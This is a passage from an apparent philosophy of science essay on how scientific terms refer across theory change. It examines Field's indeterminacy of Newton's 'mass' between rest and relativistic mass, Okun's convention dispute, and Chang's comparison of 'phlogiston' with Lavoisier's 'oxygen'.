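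Bishop and Stich say they would accept any cogent argument that a theory of reference describes the right relation. The obvious way to construct one is to test the theory on words people already agree about. If it implies that "oxygen" and "electron" refer and "phlogiston" does not, that is some reason to trust it. But a realist who uses these verdicts as evidence for the theory can't then cite the theory as evidence for the same verdicts.

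This kind of circularity need not ruin a theory. A linguist who writes a grammar to fit the sentences that speakers accept can use it to judge a new sentence, though not to prove that the speakers were right about the old ones. But the dispute over realism is about the cases used to choose the theory. Cummiskey opens his paper with Putnam's demand that a theory of reference block the meta-induction. If philosophers choose a theory partly because it makes Bohr's "electron" refer, they learn nothing about Bohr by applying it to him. Philosophers also disagree about the standard cases. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that some of the phlogiston theory's central terms can be regarded as referring.

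Hao openly sets out to give realists a theory on which "oxygen" and "electron" keep their referents and "phlogiston" never had one. Hao leaves the question of how this would help against Laudan to future work, and so does not use the theory to defend the verdicts it was designed to deliver.

The theory is still worth examining because it relies less on hindsight than Putnam's. Causal descriptions of the kind Psillos required tend to turn out false. Hao makes the description exactly true by restricting it to the circumstances in which the scientists were working. The description includes the causal properties that the thing displays in an experiment and instructions for building and running the apparatus. For example, a cloud chamber is much too coarse to show that electrons lack a definite position and momentum, so the early physicists' mistake about this does not matter within the chamber's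 limits. Anyone who builds a cloud chamber from the old instructions today will still detect electrons.

The instructions also help explain how Priestley referred to oxygen. Rivat had proposed restricting an old description to the range over which the old theory is accurate. Hao points out that this doesn't work for Priestley, because his theory that air is fit to breathe when it can take up phlogiston from the lungs is not accurate over any range. But Priestley knew how he had made the gas and what it did to a candle flame, and Hao thinks this was enough to single it out. This knowledge also answers the qua problem, provided the procedure and the observed effects together pick out only oxygen.

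Hao uses Keith Donnellan's distinction between describing something one already has in mind and describing whatever happens to fit to explain how Priestley's uses differed. Before Priestley isolated the gas, he could use "dephlogisticated air" only for whatever fitted the description. During his experiments, and whenever he was reporting them, he had the gas in the jar in mind, so he referred to it even though the description was wrong. An interpreter can use dates and laboratory reports to tell these uses apart, which is an improvement on looking for a dominant intention. Hao admits that some uses will remain ambiguous.

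Hao's account relies on hindsight again when it distinguishes "electron" from "phlogiston". Hao can't let reliable procedures alone fix reference, as Hasok Chang suggests, because chemists had reliable procedures involving phlogiston too. Causal properties are supposed to exclude phlogiston, since nothing has the ones chemists attributed to it, however carefully one specifies the experiment. But electrons don't strictly have definite positions either, and Hao excuses the belief that they do because they appear to have them under the experimental conditions of the time. A defender of phlogiston could likewise say that something appears to leave a burning log. Hao would answer that quantum electrodynamics, the modern theory of electrons and light, explains why physicists can treat electrons in a cloud chamber as having positions, whereas modern chemistry offers no such explanation for phlogiston.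 This is a good reason to treat the two words differently, but nobody could have given it when cloud chambers were new.

A better test would use a word with no agreed verdict, such as Hao's example of "quark". Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964 without tying them closely to any particular experiment. On Hao's theory, his word referred to something then only if something fitted his description exactly, and it is debatable whether anything did. Once experimenters had connected the model to observations, in 1969, physicists could use the word for the particles themselves. This is a real consequence of the theory, since Hao did not build it to deliver this result. But it is hard to see what could count against the result, because physicists have no settled opinion about when "quark" began to refer and do not need one for their work.

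## What if the new theory offers two equally good translations?

Modern chemistry has only one plausible referent for Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", so interpreters argue over which of his uses referred to it. Special relativity, by contrast, contains two quantities that Newton's "mass" could have referred to. Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) argues that the word was related to both but did not determinately refer to either.

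Rest mass, which Field calls proper mass, is the mass that someone moving along with a body would measure, and all observers agree on its value. Relativistic mass is greater when the body is moving. To calculate it, one multiplies the rest mass by a factor γ, which depends on the body's speed *v* and the speed of light *c*:

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg passes an observer at 0.6 of the speed of light. Then *v*²/*c*² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and γ is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The body's relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. According to relativity, its momentum is γ times its rest mass times its velocity, or 0.75 kg times the speed of light.

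Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass does not depend on its motion. In relativity, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 times the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg and a momentum of 0.75, in units where the speed of light is 1. If "mass" means relativistic mass, Newton was right about momentum, since 1.25 times 0.6 is 0.75. But he was wrong that mass does not depend on motion, because the same body has a relativistic mass of only 1 kg for someone travelling with it. If "mass" means rest mass, he was right that mass does not depend on motion, but his rule gives a momentum of 0.6, which is a fifth too low. Each reading makes one of the two beliefs true and the other false, so an interpreter can't choose between them by asking which makes more of Newton's sentences true.

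No measurement available to Newton could have distinguished relativistic mass from rest mass. The Earth moves around the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the relativistic mass of a 1 kg body exceeds its rest mass by about five millionths of a gram.

### Partial denotation

Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, quotes Field's conclusion that "mass" "partially denoted" each quantity and fully denoted neither. A word partially denotes each of several things when nothing settles which one it refers to. This is more informative than saying the word failed to refer, because Field can still say which of Newton's sentences were true.

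He evaluates a sentence on each of its admissible readings. Each reading assigns to "mass" one of the things the word partially denotes, and keeps that assignment throughout the sentence. The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

"The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. The Earth's rest mass is about 81 times the Moon's, and the two bodies move so slowly relative to each other that their relativistic masses have practically the same ratio. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it is true of relativistic mass but false of rest mass. "Mass does not depend on motion" is also neither, since it is true only of rest mass. But if Newton joins these last two sentences with "and", the result is false, because each reading makes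 one half false. Field can therefore say that Newton's mechanics as a whole was false and that Newton said many true things about mass, without deciding which quantity he meant. Someone who had to act on Newton's word could rely on the sentences that are true on both readings.

The rule has the odd consequence that if Newton joins the same two sentences with "or", he says something true, although neither half is true. Anyone who thinks ordinary vague words lack sharp boundaries faces much the same consequence. Many people would accept that a moderately well-off man is either rich or not rich, while denying that there is a fact about which he is.

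Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, with an example from before Newton. People then used "heavier than" without distinguishing weight from mass, which are almost perfectly correlated near the ground. Field thinks that if a rock on the Moon has more mass than a rock on Earth but weighs less, there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the old sense. He rejects the suggestion that the phrase stood for nothing, because then nobody before Newton would have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another.

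In Field's view, Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and Einstein discovered the same about "more massive than". Physicists may one day discover this about our own words. Stephen Leeds grants that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate, but denies that it makes sense to say this of our own. Field suspects that Leeds is relying on the idea that other people's words refer only relative to a translation into ours, and that sometimes no translation is best. Field replies that we already have reason to suspect that some current terms are indeterminate. Physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace the fields Einstein used to describe gravitation, but they still use those fields because they don't know what will replace them. The words for these fields probably neither refer straightforwardly nor fail to refer altogether.

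Field seems right that we should treat our own terms and our predecessors' terms the same way. Otherwise a word would become indeterminate only when later speakers looked back on it, even though nothing about how its users had spoken would have changed. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this is usually harmless because it does not usually leave their reference indeterminate. "Mass" would then be an unusual case, because two things fit its imprecise definition about equally well.

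### How good is the tie?

The tie at one each depends on counting only two sentences. The Russian physicist Lev Okun gives a longer list in *The concept of mass (mass, energy, relativity)* (1989), where he sets out six properties of mass in Newtonian mechanics and asks which of them still hold in relativity. By "mass" he means rest mass, and four of his six answers are no. We can also use his equations to answer the same questions for relativistic mass.

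| Newtonian claim about mass | True of rest mass? | True of relativistic mass? |
|---|---|---|
| It measures the amount of matter | No | No |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | No | Yes, if the parts move freely |
| The mass of an isolated system stays constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is the same for all observers in uniform motion | Yes | No |
| It measures a body's inertia | No | Partly |
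| It determines gravitational attraction | No | No |

To illustrate the second row, suppose that two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their momenta cancel, and their total energy makes the rest mass of the pair 2.5 kg rather than 2 kg. Their relativistic masses, 1.25 kg each, do add up to 2.5 kg. The fifth row has "partly" because relativistic mass gives the right momentum but not always the right acceleration. Each of these bodies responds to a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kg, but to a push from behind as if it were about 1.95 kg.

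Relativistic mass does slightly better on this list, but that is only weak evidence against Okun's view that rest mass is the Newtonian one, because the total depends on how one divides the theory into claims. Someone could split inertia into two claims, or drop the claim about the amount of matter as too vague, and get a different total. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, similarly depends on the language used.

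An interpreter could instead ask which claims mattered most to Newton. He defined mass as quantity of matter, which suggests something a body keeps however it moves, and this favours rest mass. But he also defined quantity of motion, which we call momentum, as the product of velocity and quantity of matter. If that is a definition, reading "mass" as rest mass can't make it false. The reading does make false Newton's claim that the total quantity of motion is conserved when bodies collide, because rest mass times velocity is not conserved at high speeds. The interpreter still has to decide how much that error counts against the reading.

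This sort of weighing cannot break some ties. Field borrows an example from Robert Brandom about an isolated community that invents complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\". We call them *i* and −*i*. Nothing could show which of their symbols means our *i*, because swapping *i* and −*i* throughout mathematics leaves every true statement true. Rest mass and relativistic mass cannot be swapped in this way, so a good argument could in principle favour one of them.

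### Earman and Fine's reply

John Earman and Arthur Fine thought there was such an argument. In a passage from *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that Rivadulla quotes, they say there is "strong evidence" that Newton's "mass" has the same denotation as "proper mass".

The best support for this comes from the four-dimensional form of relativity, which Hermann Minkowski developed a few years after Einstein's first paper. Rivadulla, who thinks Earman and Fine are basically correct, sets out the mathematics. Physicists combine a body's energy and momentum into one quantity with four components, and its length is the body's rest mass. For the body in the example, in units where *c* is 1, the energy is 1.25 and the momentum is 0.75. In this geometry one subtracts the squares instead of adding them, so the length is √(1.25² − 0.75²), which is 1. Observers who see the body move at other speeds find different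 energies and momenta, but they all get 1 for the length.

The four-component quantity also equals the rest mass times a "four-velocity". The spatial part of the four-velocity is the distance that the body covers, as the observer measures it, for each second on a clock that travels with the body. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the travelling clock advances only 0.8 seconds for each second of the observer's. The body therefore covers 0.6 light-seconds in 0.8 of its own seconds, a rate of 0.75. Multiplying this by a rest mass of 1 kg gives the correct momentum. Rest mass now satisfies both of Newton's sentences, so it is the better translation.

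Changing the translation of "velocity" breaks the tie. Newton assumed that all clocks keep the same time, so he had no reason to say whose clock he meant. One could therefore argue that his "velocity" partially denoted both rates. Letting the translations of the two words change together is somewhat fair, since Field also accepts that the readings of different words can be linked. Only the combination of rest mass and the travelling clock makes both sentences true.

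The new reading causes trouble in other sentences about velocity. No clock can travel with light, so on this reading light has no velocity, yet astronomers in Newton's day had already estimated its velocity. An interpreter could use the travelling clock when Newton discusses momentum and the observer's clock when he discusses light. But Kitcher's critics accused him of doing this with "dephlogisticated air", using later knowledge to choose a referent for each use.

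On balance, Earman and Fine's reply weakens Field's case. Field argues for indeterminacy on the grounds that the considerations on each side are about equally strong, but they are less equal once other words can be reinterpreted too. Rest mass then looks like the better candidate, but it is harder to accept that Newton's word "mass" determinately referred to it, because its advantage appears only in a geometry he did not have and depends on a distinction between clocks he would have rejected.

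*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2010) defends stable reference more generally. Norton argues that whether reference survives a change of theory depends on how closely packed the possible referents are. If they are far apart, a speaker can be wrong about many details and still refer to the nearest one. Newtonian and relativistic physicists assign the same mass to the Moon, apart from errors they can hardly measure, and Norton thinks this is enough for them to refer to the same property. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that every change in a theory gives its words new referents. But it doesn't help us choose between Field's candidates, because at the Moon's speed both have almost exactly the value Newton would have given. Two candidates this close are enough to cause Field's problem, even if all the others are far away.

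### A change of convention

Physicists have also changed which quantity they call "mass" without changing the theory. This makes the case a useful test of whether judgments about what Newton meant depend on how later physicists use the word.

In *The Concept of Mass* (1989), Okun traces relativistic mass to physicists who applied Newton's formulas at speeds where they no longer hold. Hendrik Lorentz introduced masses that increase with velocity in 1899. In 1912 Richard Tolman started from the rule that momentum is mass times velocity and insisted that a moving body's mass is therefore γ times its rest mass. Wolfgang Pauli kept this usage in his influential 1921 survey of relativity. Lev Landau and Evgenii Lifshitz dropped it in a 1940 textbook, where "mass" alone means rest mass. Particle physicists came to write the same way, but popular books and most teaching texts did not.

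Each side kept part of what Newton said about mass. In a later article, Okun concedes that the early supporters of relativistic mass could justify it by their wish to preserve mass's Newtonian role, above all as a measure of inertia. Those who preferred rest mass preserved its independence of motion. The two conventions correspond to the two translations that tie in Field's account.

Okun campaigned for physicists to use only rest mass and to call it "mass". *Physics Today*, which had published his article, printed letters about it with his replies as *Putting to Rest Mass Misconceptions* (1990). But T. R. Sandin defended relativistic mass in 1991 for the beautiful simplicity of the picture it gives, and Khrapko (2000), in *What is mass?*, complained that going back to the Newtonian concept had caused serious confusion. Akyüz (2017), in *Standing on their shoulders*, credits Okun's article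 with triggering the change in school and college textbooks. But the fourth edition of one textbook, quoted in *On the Use of Relativistic Mass in Various Published Works*, states that mass is independent of motion and, two pages later, that it varies with speed. In 2006 Okun lamented, in *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year*, that supporters of relativistic mass did not seem to be getting fewer. By 2020, a review of how relativity is taught, *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity*, called invariant mass, which is rest mass, the accepted notion and described the debate as often more semantic than physical.

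The predictions were the same throughout. The body in the example has a momentum of 0.75 whether one attaches γ to the mass or writes it separately. Okun himself reports a friend's remark that engineers who use the old concepts design particle accelerators correctly. He favors the change mainly because it suits the symmetry of the theory and confuses students less. These are good reasons for choosing a vocabulary, but not evidence about what Newton meant.

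### Did the verdicts on Newton change too?

Some verdicts clearly relied on the convention of their time. In *Mass, Momentum, Energy, and Action*, a chapter of his 1920s popular book on relativity, Bertrand Russell wrote that mass had turned out to be relative to the observer. He concluded that the traditional conception lacked the "definiteness" people had ascribed to it, though he added that using proper mass could remedy this. Feyerabend contrasted classical mass, an intrinsic property of a body, with relativistic mass, which depends on the observer's frame of reference. His contrast holds only under the older convention, since rest mass does not depend on the frame.

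After the change, physicists could use the new convention to argue the other way. The physicist Steven Weinberg did so against Kuhn in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* (1998), observing that "mass" now most often means rest mass, much as it did before Einstein. Rivadulla goes further and concludes that the word kept its reference. He follows Okun in holding that relativity has only one mass, which is the same for every observer.

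Rivadulla's argument has a gap, because the invariance of what we now call "mass" identifies the quantity we have chosen but doesn't settle whether Newton's word referred to the same one. He also says that momentum and force kept their reference, although their relativistic expressions differ from Newton's by factors of γ. If "momentum" can keep its referent despite a factor of γ, such a factor can't rule out relativistic mass as the referent of "mass".

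Okun also argues, without relying on usage, that the relativistic equations reduce to Newton's at low speeds and that the *m* in them is the ordinary Newtonian mass. This is correct, but γ approaches 1 at low speeds, so relativistic mass also reduces to Newtonian mass.

Other verdicts did not follow the convention. Feyerabend also denied that rest mass was the classical mass, so he could have kept his conclusion without his contrast. Earman and Fine chose rest mass in 1977, twelve years before Okun's article. Max Jammer, a historian of physics, wrote in 2000 that there was still no cogent reason to identify rest mass with Newton's mass. In *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability*, Delhôtel (2018) recognises the invariant quantity but still thinks followers of Kuhn and Feyerabend can uphold their view.

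These are only a handful of authors, and nobody seems to have surveyed opinion before and after the change. Even if more people now identify Newton's mass with rest mass, the new convention may not be the cause. Minkowski's geometry gives physicists a reason to call rest mass "mass" and gives philosophers the best argument for Earman and Fine's verdict, so the convention and the verdict could both have become more popular as more people learned the geometry. The convention's effect is clearest in Weinberg and Rivadulla, because they cite present usage as a reason.

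Relativistic mass is still one of Field's two candidates even if physicists drop the name, because it is a body's total energy divided by *c*², and physicists who never use the term still calculate with that energy. Field restated his argument some years after Okun began his campaign against the term. He described the candidates as rest mass and "momentum per unit velocity", and he still thought that nothing in Newton's use of "mass" decided between them.

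## Are kept terms and dropped terms judged by the same standard?

Physicists kept using the word "mass" after Einstein, and most of the argument about Newton has been over which relativistic quantity he was referring to. Few people ask whether he was referring to anything. Chemists stopped using "phlogiston", and the usual verdict is that it referred to nothing. The obvious explanation for the difference is that Newton was much closer to the truth, but Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, suspects that the verdicts also depend on which words scientists happened to keep. In *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change* (2011), he argues that scientists have often been careless in deciding which objects of study to keep when theories change, and that historians and philosophers have accepted these decisions too readily. His main comparison is between phlogiston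 and oxygen.

### Two faulty descriptions

Lavoisier coined the word "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid-former" because he thought oxygen was what made acids acidic. But hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. He also thought oxygen gas was a compound of an "oxygen base" and caloric, a weightless fluid of heat. In his view, when something burned, the base joined the fuel and the caloric escaped, which made the fire hot. Caloric doesn't exist, so nothing in nature is quite what Lavoisier took oxygen to be, but hardly anyone doubts that he was referring to oxygen.

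These beliefs were important to Lavoisier's chemistry. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, points out that caloric takes up the first chapter of Lavoisier's 1789 textbook and stands with light at the top of his table of simple substances. The table also includes a "muriatic radical", which Lavoisier expected to find once the oxygen was removed from muriatic acid. Chemists at the time also knew of exceptions to his account of burning. He thought that the heat came out of a gas as it condensed into a liquid or solid, but burning charcoal gives off plenty of heat and produces a gas. Gunpowder burns without any air, using oxygen already in solid form. Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of Lavoisier's closest allies, raised the problem of gunpowder.

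Like Lavoisier, the phlogiston chemists held beliefs that later chemists rejected and performed operations that anyone could repeat. When they heated a calx, the powdery substance left when a metal burns or rusts, with charcoal, they got the metal back. They explained this by saying that charcoal is rich in phlogiston and passes it to the calx. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) describes a more striking experiment from 1783. Priestley heated calx of lead in a closed vessel of "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston itself. The volume of gas fell, and Priestley concluded that the lead had absorbed the gas. Lavoisier later explained this by saying that the calx had given off oxygen, which combined with the hydrogen to form water.

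Chang finds the continuity of chemistry in operations that can be repeated. A chemist today can still make Priestley's dephlogisticated air by heating the red calx of mercury, and can still turn lead calx into lead with hydrogen. If repeatable operations are enough to justify keeping the word "oxygen" after chemists gave up caloric and the oxygen theory of acids, why don't they also justify keeping "phlogiston"?

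Part of the answer is that the two operations have different products. Heating mercury calx gives the chemist a jar of gas to point to as what "oxygen" means. When the chemist heats lead calx with charcoal, the product is a piece of lead, and nobody thought that lead was phlogiston. "Phlogiston" stood for something that had supposedly passed into the lead, and repeating the operation does not show that anything did.

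But this answer doesn't cover chemists who identified phlogiston with inflammable air, as Henry Cavendish did in 1766, Priestley did for a time, and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan still did in 1787. They had a recipe and a sample, which is all that a causal theory of reference requires. On that theory, Priestley was referring to hydrogen when he talked about the phlogiston in his vessel, and his mistake was to think that metals contain it. Anyone who accepts this argument for oxygen should also accept it for phlogiston.

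### What else phlogiston could have been

Chemists have offered other translations of "phlogiston" besides hydrogen. James St John, a supporter of Lavoisier who accepted the oxygen theory, agreed in a 1788 preface that the matter of heat comes from the air and not from the fuel. Boantza and Gal quote his comment that "it is still phlogiston with its most distinguishing attributes". He didn't mind whether people called it phlogiston, caloric or fire. A charitable interpreter in 1788 could therefore have said that phlogiston chemists had been referring to caloric all along, though that verdict would have lasted only until physicists gave up caloric.

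In a lecture of 1871, printed in *Abstracts of Lectures Delivered at the Royal Institution*, the chemist William Odling proposed that phlogiston was what his contemporaries called potential energy. Odling accepted Lavoisier's theory of combustion, and thought a chemist could still state it in almost the same words. But he suggested that the older theory might contain "an element of permanent vitality and truth". Its founders, Johann Becher and Georg Stahl, had noticed that charcoal and lead can both give out heat and light, and that both leave an inert residue. The charcoal residue weighs less than the original charcoal and the lead residue weighs more than the original lead, but this difference seemed trifling to them beside the likeness. Odling's translation also suits some of the theory's last defenders. According to the SHiPS Resource Center, an educational site on the history of science,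 they were generally interested in heat, light and other matters we would now class under energy.

The American chemist Gilbert Newton Lewis compared phlogiston to electrons in *The Anatomy of Science* (1926). When a metal rusts, it loses electrons to oxygen, and when a chemist turns the calx back into metal, the metal regains them. Lewis thought the phlogiston theory would have kept its reputation if its supporters had said that a burning substance gives its phlogiston to the oxygen in the air and then combines with that oxygen. Chang adds that phlogiston chemists thought metals are all shiny and ductile because they are all rich in phlogiston, and that physicists now explain these properties by electrons that move freely through the metal. Lavoisier's followers treated metals as separate elements and stopped asking why they were alike.

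Neither translation fits well. Energy isn't a substance, and the energy that a fire releases belongs to the fuel and oxygen together, not the fuel alone. Electrons are at least particles of matter, but the calx is full of them too, and they end up in the products of the fire instead of escaping. People still disagree about which is better. Habashi (2006), in a polemic in the *Bulletin for the History of Chemistry*, replied to an article that identified phlogiston with the Gibbs chemical potential of a material relative to its oxide, which roughly measures how readily the material combines with oxygen. Habashi objected that this made the phlogiston theory rather complicated, and preferred the electron because it was simpler. Simplicity may be a good reason for a teacher to choose the electron, but it isn't evidence about what Stahl was referring to.

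Each translator also found something in phlogiston that was prominent in the science of his own time. St John found caloric, Odling found energy, and Lewis, who had explained chemical bonds as shared pairs of electrons, found electrons. This is a reason to distrust all three translations as accounts of what earlier chemists meant. But Chang only needs them to show that chemists could have kept the word and changed the theory around it, as they did with "oxygen". If they had kept it for electrons, textbooks might now say that Stahl discovered phlogiston but was wrong about its role in fire.

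A more cautious way to credit the old theory is to look at how it classified reactions, without deciding what "phlogiston" referred to. Like chemists today, phlogiston chemists treated burning and rusting as the same kind of process, and the recovery of a metal from its calx as the reverse. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial continuity of this structural kind between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Ladyman likewise holds that phlogiston chemists were right to some extent about the causal structure of the world, and he doesn't think realism should depend on whether their terms referred.

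### Whigs and triumphalists

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised historians who wrote as if the past had been a series of victories leading up to their own society, and who sorted people into those who had helped progress and those who had held it back. He named this habit after the Whigs, an English political party. Gordin (2014), in *The Tory Interpretation of History*, a review of Chang's book *Is Water H2O?*, notes that Butterfield objected mainly to historians who made such assumptions without realising it. Historians of science now apply "whiggish" more widely, usually as a criticism, to almost any account that measures past science against present science.

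In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science* (2020), Chang distinguishes whiggism from triumphalism. Whigs assume that present science is better than past science and judge the past accordingly. Triumphalists side with whoever won. The two usually go together, but not always. A blue plaque outside Mill Hill Chapel in Leeds, where Priestley was minister, describes him as the "discoverer of oxygen". This is whiggish, because Priestley thought he had discovered dephlogisticated air. But it isn't triumphalist, since a triumphalist would have credited Lavoisier. Chang thinks the plaque is useful because it surprises people who have heard only about Lavoisier.

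Consistent whigs would hold caloric against Lavoisier as readily as they hold phlogiston against Priestley. In an earlier article that Gordin quotes, Chang says that they would also recognise phlogiston as the precursor of free electrons. People who excuse Lavoisier's errors but not Priestley's are applying a double standard. They are siding with the winner, even if they think they are judging both men by modern chemistry. Chang sees some of this even in Kitcher, who he thinks mentions Lavoisier's difficulties with heat and acids only briefly before returning at length to his opponents' difficulties.

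Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt is whiggish in Chang's sense, as is any rule that uses current science to determine what existed for past terms to refer to. Such a rule can still be fair to phlogiston, provided that interpreters try as hard to repair Stahl's description as Lavoisier's.

### The replies to Chang

Kusch doubts that there was ever a single phlogiston theory to be fair to. Chang compares Lavoisier's chemistry with "the best versions" of the phlogiston system, but Kusch objects that Chang doesn't explain how to pick them. To connect phlogiston with electrons, Chang treats it as a weightless fluid, but Cavendish and Kirwan, among the ablest phlogiston chemists, identified it with a gas they could weigh. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors wrote about links between phlogiston and electricity, but they disagreed about the nature of both. The most respected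 expert on the subject, Martinus van Marum, adopted Lavoisier's chemistry in 1785. Kusch regards Odling's and Lewis's comments as quick reconstructions of what the phlogiston theory might ideally have been.

This is a strong objection to saying that "phlogiston" meant electrons, or that it meant energy. It is an equally strong objection to saying that nobody who used the word referred to anything by it. Stahl had no sample and Kirwan did, so an interpreter may have to reach a different verdict for each.

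Other replies concern whether chemists were right to change sides. Kusch cites a count by the historian Carleton Perrin, who found that 45 French authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, that another 24 did so in the 1790s, and that only six kept resisting. Kusch argues that chemists had good reasons to change even if the experiments alone did not settle the matter, because they also knew a great deal about whose work they could trust.

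Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, think the chemistry was enough to decide between the theories. They compare the theories available in 1790 and 1791 on many subjects, from the composition of gases to the nature of heat, and find the result overwhelmingly in Lavoisier's favour. They insist that anyone who defends a phlogiston theory must defend all of it, and not borrow the best parts of several. This requirement makes a large difference because the theories contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. Priestley alone had claimed in print that dephlogisticated air was a compound of nitric acid and heat, that it was a simple substance, and that it was about nine-tenths water.

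Blumenthal and Ladyman count Lavoisier's errors against him. He held that substances burn only in oxygen, but in 1790 Johann Westrumb showed that many also burn in the gas now called chlorine. He also held that all acids contain oxygen, and prussic acid almost certainly did not. Lavoisier's theory still comes out well ahead. This largely answers Chang's complaint about one-sided comparisons, so far as the complaint is about which theory was better.

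Good reasons for abandoning a theory don't answer the complaint about reference, because the theory's words may still refer. Physicists abandoned Bohr's model of the atom but still say that Bohr was talking about electrons. Ladyman himself holds both that chemists were rational to give up phlogiston and that some of the phlogiston theory's central terms can be regarded as referring.

Gordin criticises Chang from the other side. He wants historians to understand past science on its own terms as far as they can, and objects that Chang's defence of phlogiston depends on present-day science. Chang suggests that if chemists had kept phlogiston, they might have discovered the electron sooner. But only someone who already believes in electrons can count this as a benefit, and nobody knows which other discoveries would have been delayed. Gordin mentions entropy and the analysis of spectra as possibilities.

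Chang replies that historians can't avoid judging from the present, but that there is more than one present to judge from. He judges from his own, which differs from the orthodox scientist's. He admits that he can't reject the whole of modern science, but says he can go far in "hacking away a large part of the platform on which I stand". He describes most of his historical work as both presentist and anti-whiggish.

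That is a reasonable reply about which forgotten experiments deserve attention, but it is less convincing about reference. Someone who says that phlogiston chemists were referring to electrons has to believe in electrons, so that part of orthodox science has to stay. Chang could fall back on Laudan's tactic and say that he is only applying the realists' standard more consistently than they do. He would then have no view of his own about what "phlogiston" referred to, but he doesn't need one to show that the realists are inconsistent.

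### Applying one rule to both words

The way to test for a double standard is to take each rule for deciding reference and apply it to both words.

| What the word refers to, according to the rule | Lavoisier's "oxygen" | "Phlogiston" |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever fits everything its users believed about it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whatever causes burning | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| Whatever the sample consisted of | Oxygen | Hydrogen for Kirwan; Stahl had no sample |
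| Whatever fits the description after a clear and reasonable repair | Oxygen | No clear repair |

People who apply the first rule to "phlogiston" and any of the others to "oxygen" are using a double standard. This is easy to do without noticing. People often dismiss phlogiston because nothing has the properties Stahl gave it, but the same argument would rule out Lavoisier's oxygen.

The last rule is Putnam's, and it does separate the two words. Without the claims about acids and caloric, Lavoisier's description is still of a gas that makes up part of the air, combines with metals when they burn, and accounts for the weight they gain, and only oxygen fits that. To repair Stahl's description, an interpreter has to give up either the claim that phlogiston is a substance or the claim that burning bodies release it. "Phlogiston" would refer to energy after the first repair and to electrons after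 the second, and it is hard to see what in Stahl's writings could decide between them. Putnam requires the repair to be unambiguous, so "oxygen" passes and "phlogiston" fails. An interpreter who reaches the usual verdicts this way has judged both words by the same standard.

Field would probably not call a word empty just because it is ambiguous. Stahl's "phlogiston" could be said to partially denote both energy and electrons, much as Newton's "mass" partially denoted two things, but the case for "phlogiston" is weaker. "Metals lose phlogiston when they rust" would be true, because metals lose both. But either candidate for "mass" would make nearly all of Newton's calculations right, whereas phlogiston chemists made few calculations that energy or electrons would make right. Energy and electrons also have little in common apart from their part in reactions like burning.

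The charge therefore holds against the reasons people often give for the usual verdicts, and against the verdict on Kirwan, but not against every way of reaching the verdict on Stahl. It is still unclear how anyone knows which repairs are reasonable. Removing acidity from Lavoisier's description of oxygen seems like a small change to a modern chemist, but Lavoisier had named oxygen after it. In 1784 Cavendish pointed out that muriatic acid did not behave as the theory of acids required, but Lavoisier was confident that chemists would extract oxygen from it once they had better techniques.

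## Could the verdict have been reached before the new theory arrived?

Psillos's core causal description includes only the properties a thing needs to play its causal role, so an interpreter can use it to decide which parts of an old description may be dropped. The interpreter supposes that a belief about the thing is false and asks whether the thing could still play that role. If it couldn't, the belief belongs to the core. Phlogiston could not have played its role in combustion if it had stayed in the burning body, so its release belongs to the core. Burning bodies release no such substance, so the word "phlogiston" fails to refer.

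"Ether" can refer to the electromagnetic field because Psillos puts the carrying of light waves in the core and leaves out what the carrier was made of. He had reason to want this result because, as Stanford notes, he accepts that the ether played a crucial part in the wave theory's successes. If "ether" referred to nothing, he could hardly go on inferring reference from success.

Stanford objects that Psillos's rule invites realists to choose the core "with one eye on current theories' claims about nature". Anyone who knows that physics has abandoned the mechanical ether can easily decide that its being mechanical was never essential. It is harder to say whether a physicist in 1873 could have identified the same properties as inessential. Stanford demands "prospectively applicable" criteria, ones that scientists could have applied to past theories at the time and that we can apply to our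 own theories now. A prospective criterion of reference, then, is a test that someone could have applied before the successor theory existed.

### What Maxwell, Weismann and Lavoisier thought essential

James Clerk Maxwell considered almost exactly Psillos's question at the end of his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873). He asked, in effect, whether anything but a material could fill the ether's role, and he answered no. Energy takes time to pass from one body to another, so in between it must be somewhere, and Maxwell could not see how it could exist at a point of empty space. He concluded that a medium must hold it, and quoted a remark that energy "cannot be contained in any vessel except the inmost substance of material things". Physicists now think that the field holds the energy and needs no material underneath it.

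The biologist August Weismann made a similar mistake about heredity in 1892. He correctly located the hereditary material in the nuclei of cells. But because the cells of a body differ greatly from one another, he reasoned that the material controlling them must differ too. Each cell division in the embryo would have to give the two new cells different portions, until every cell had only the material that determined its own character. Weismann called this conclusion "inevitable". Biologists now think that nearly every cell carries the full set of hereditary material and that cells differ because they use different parts of it.

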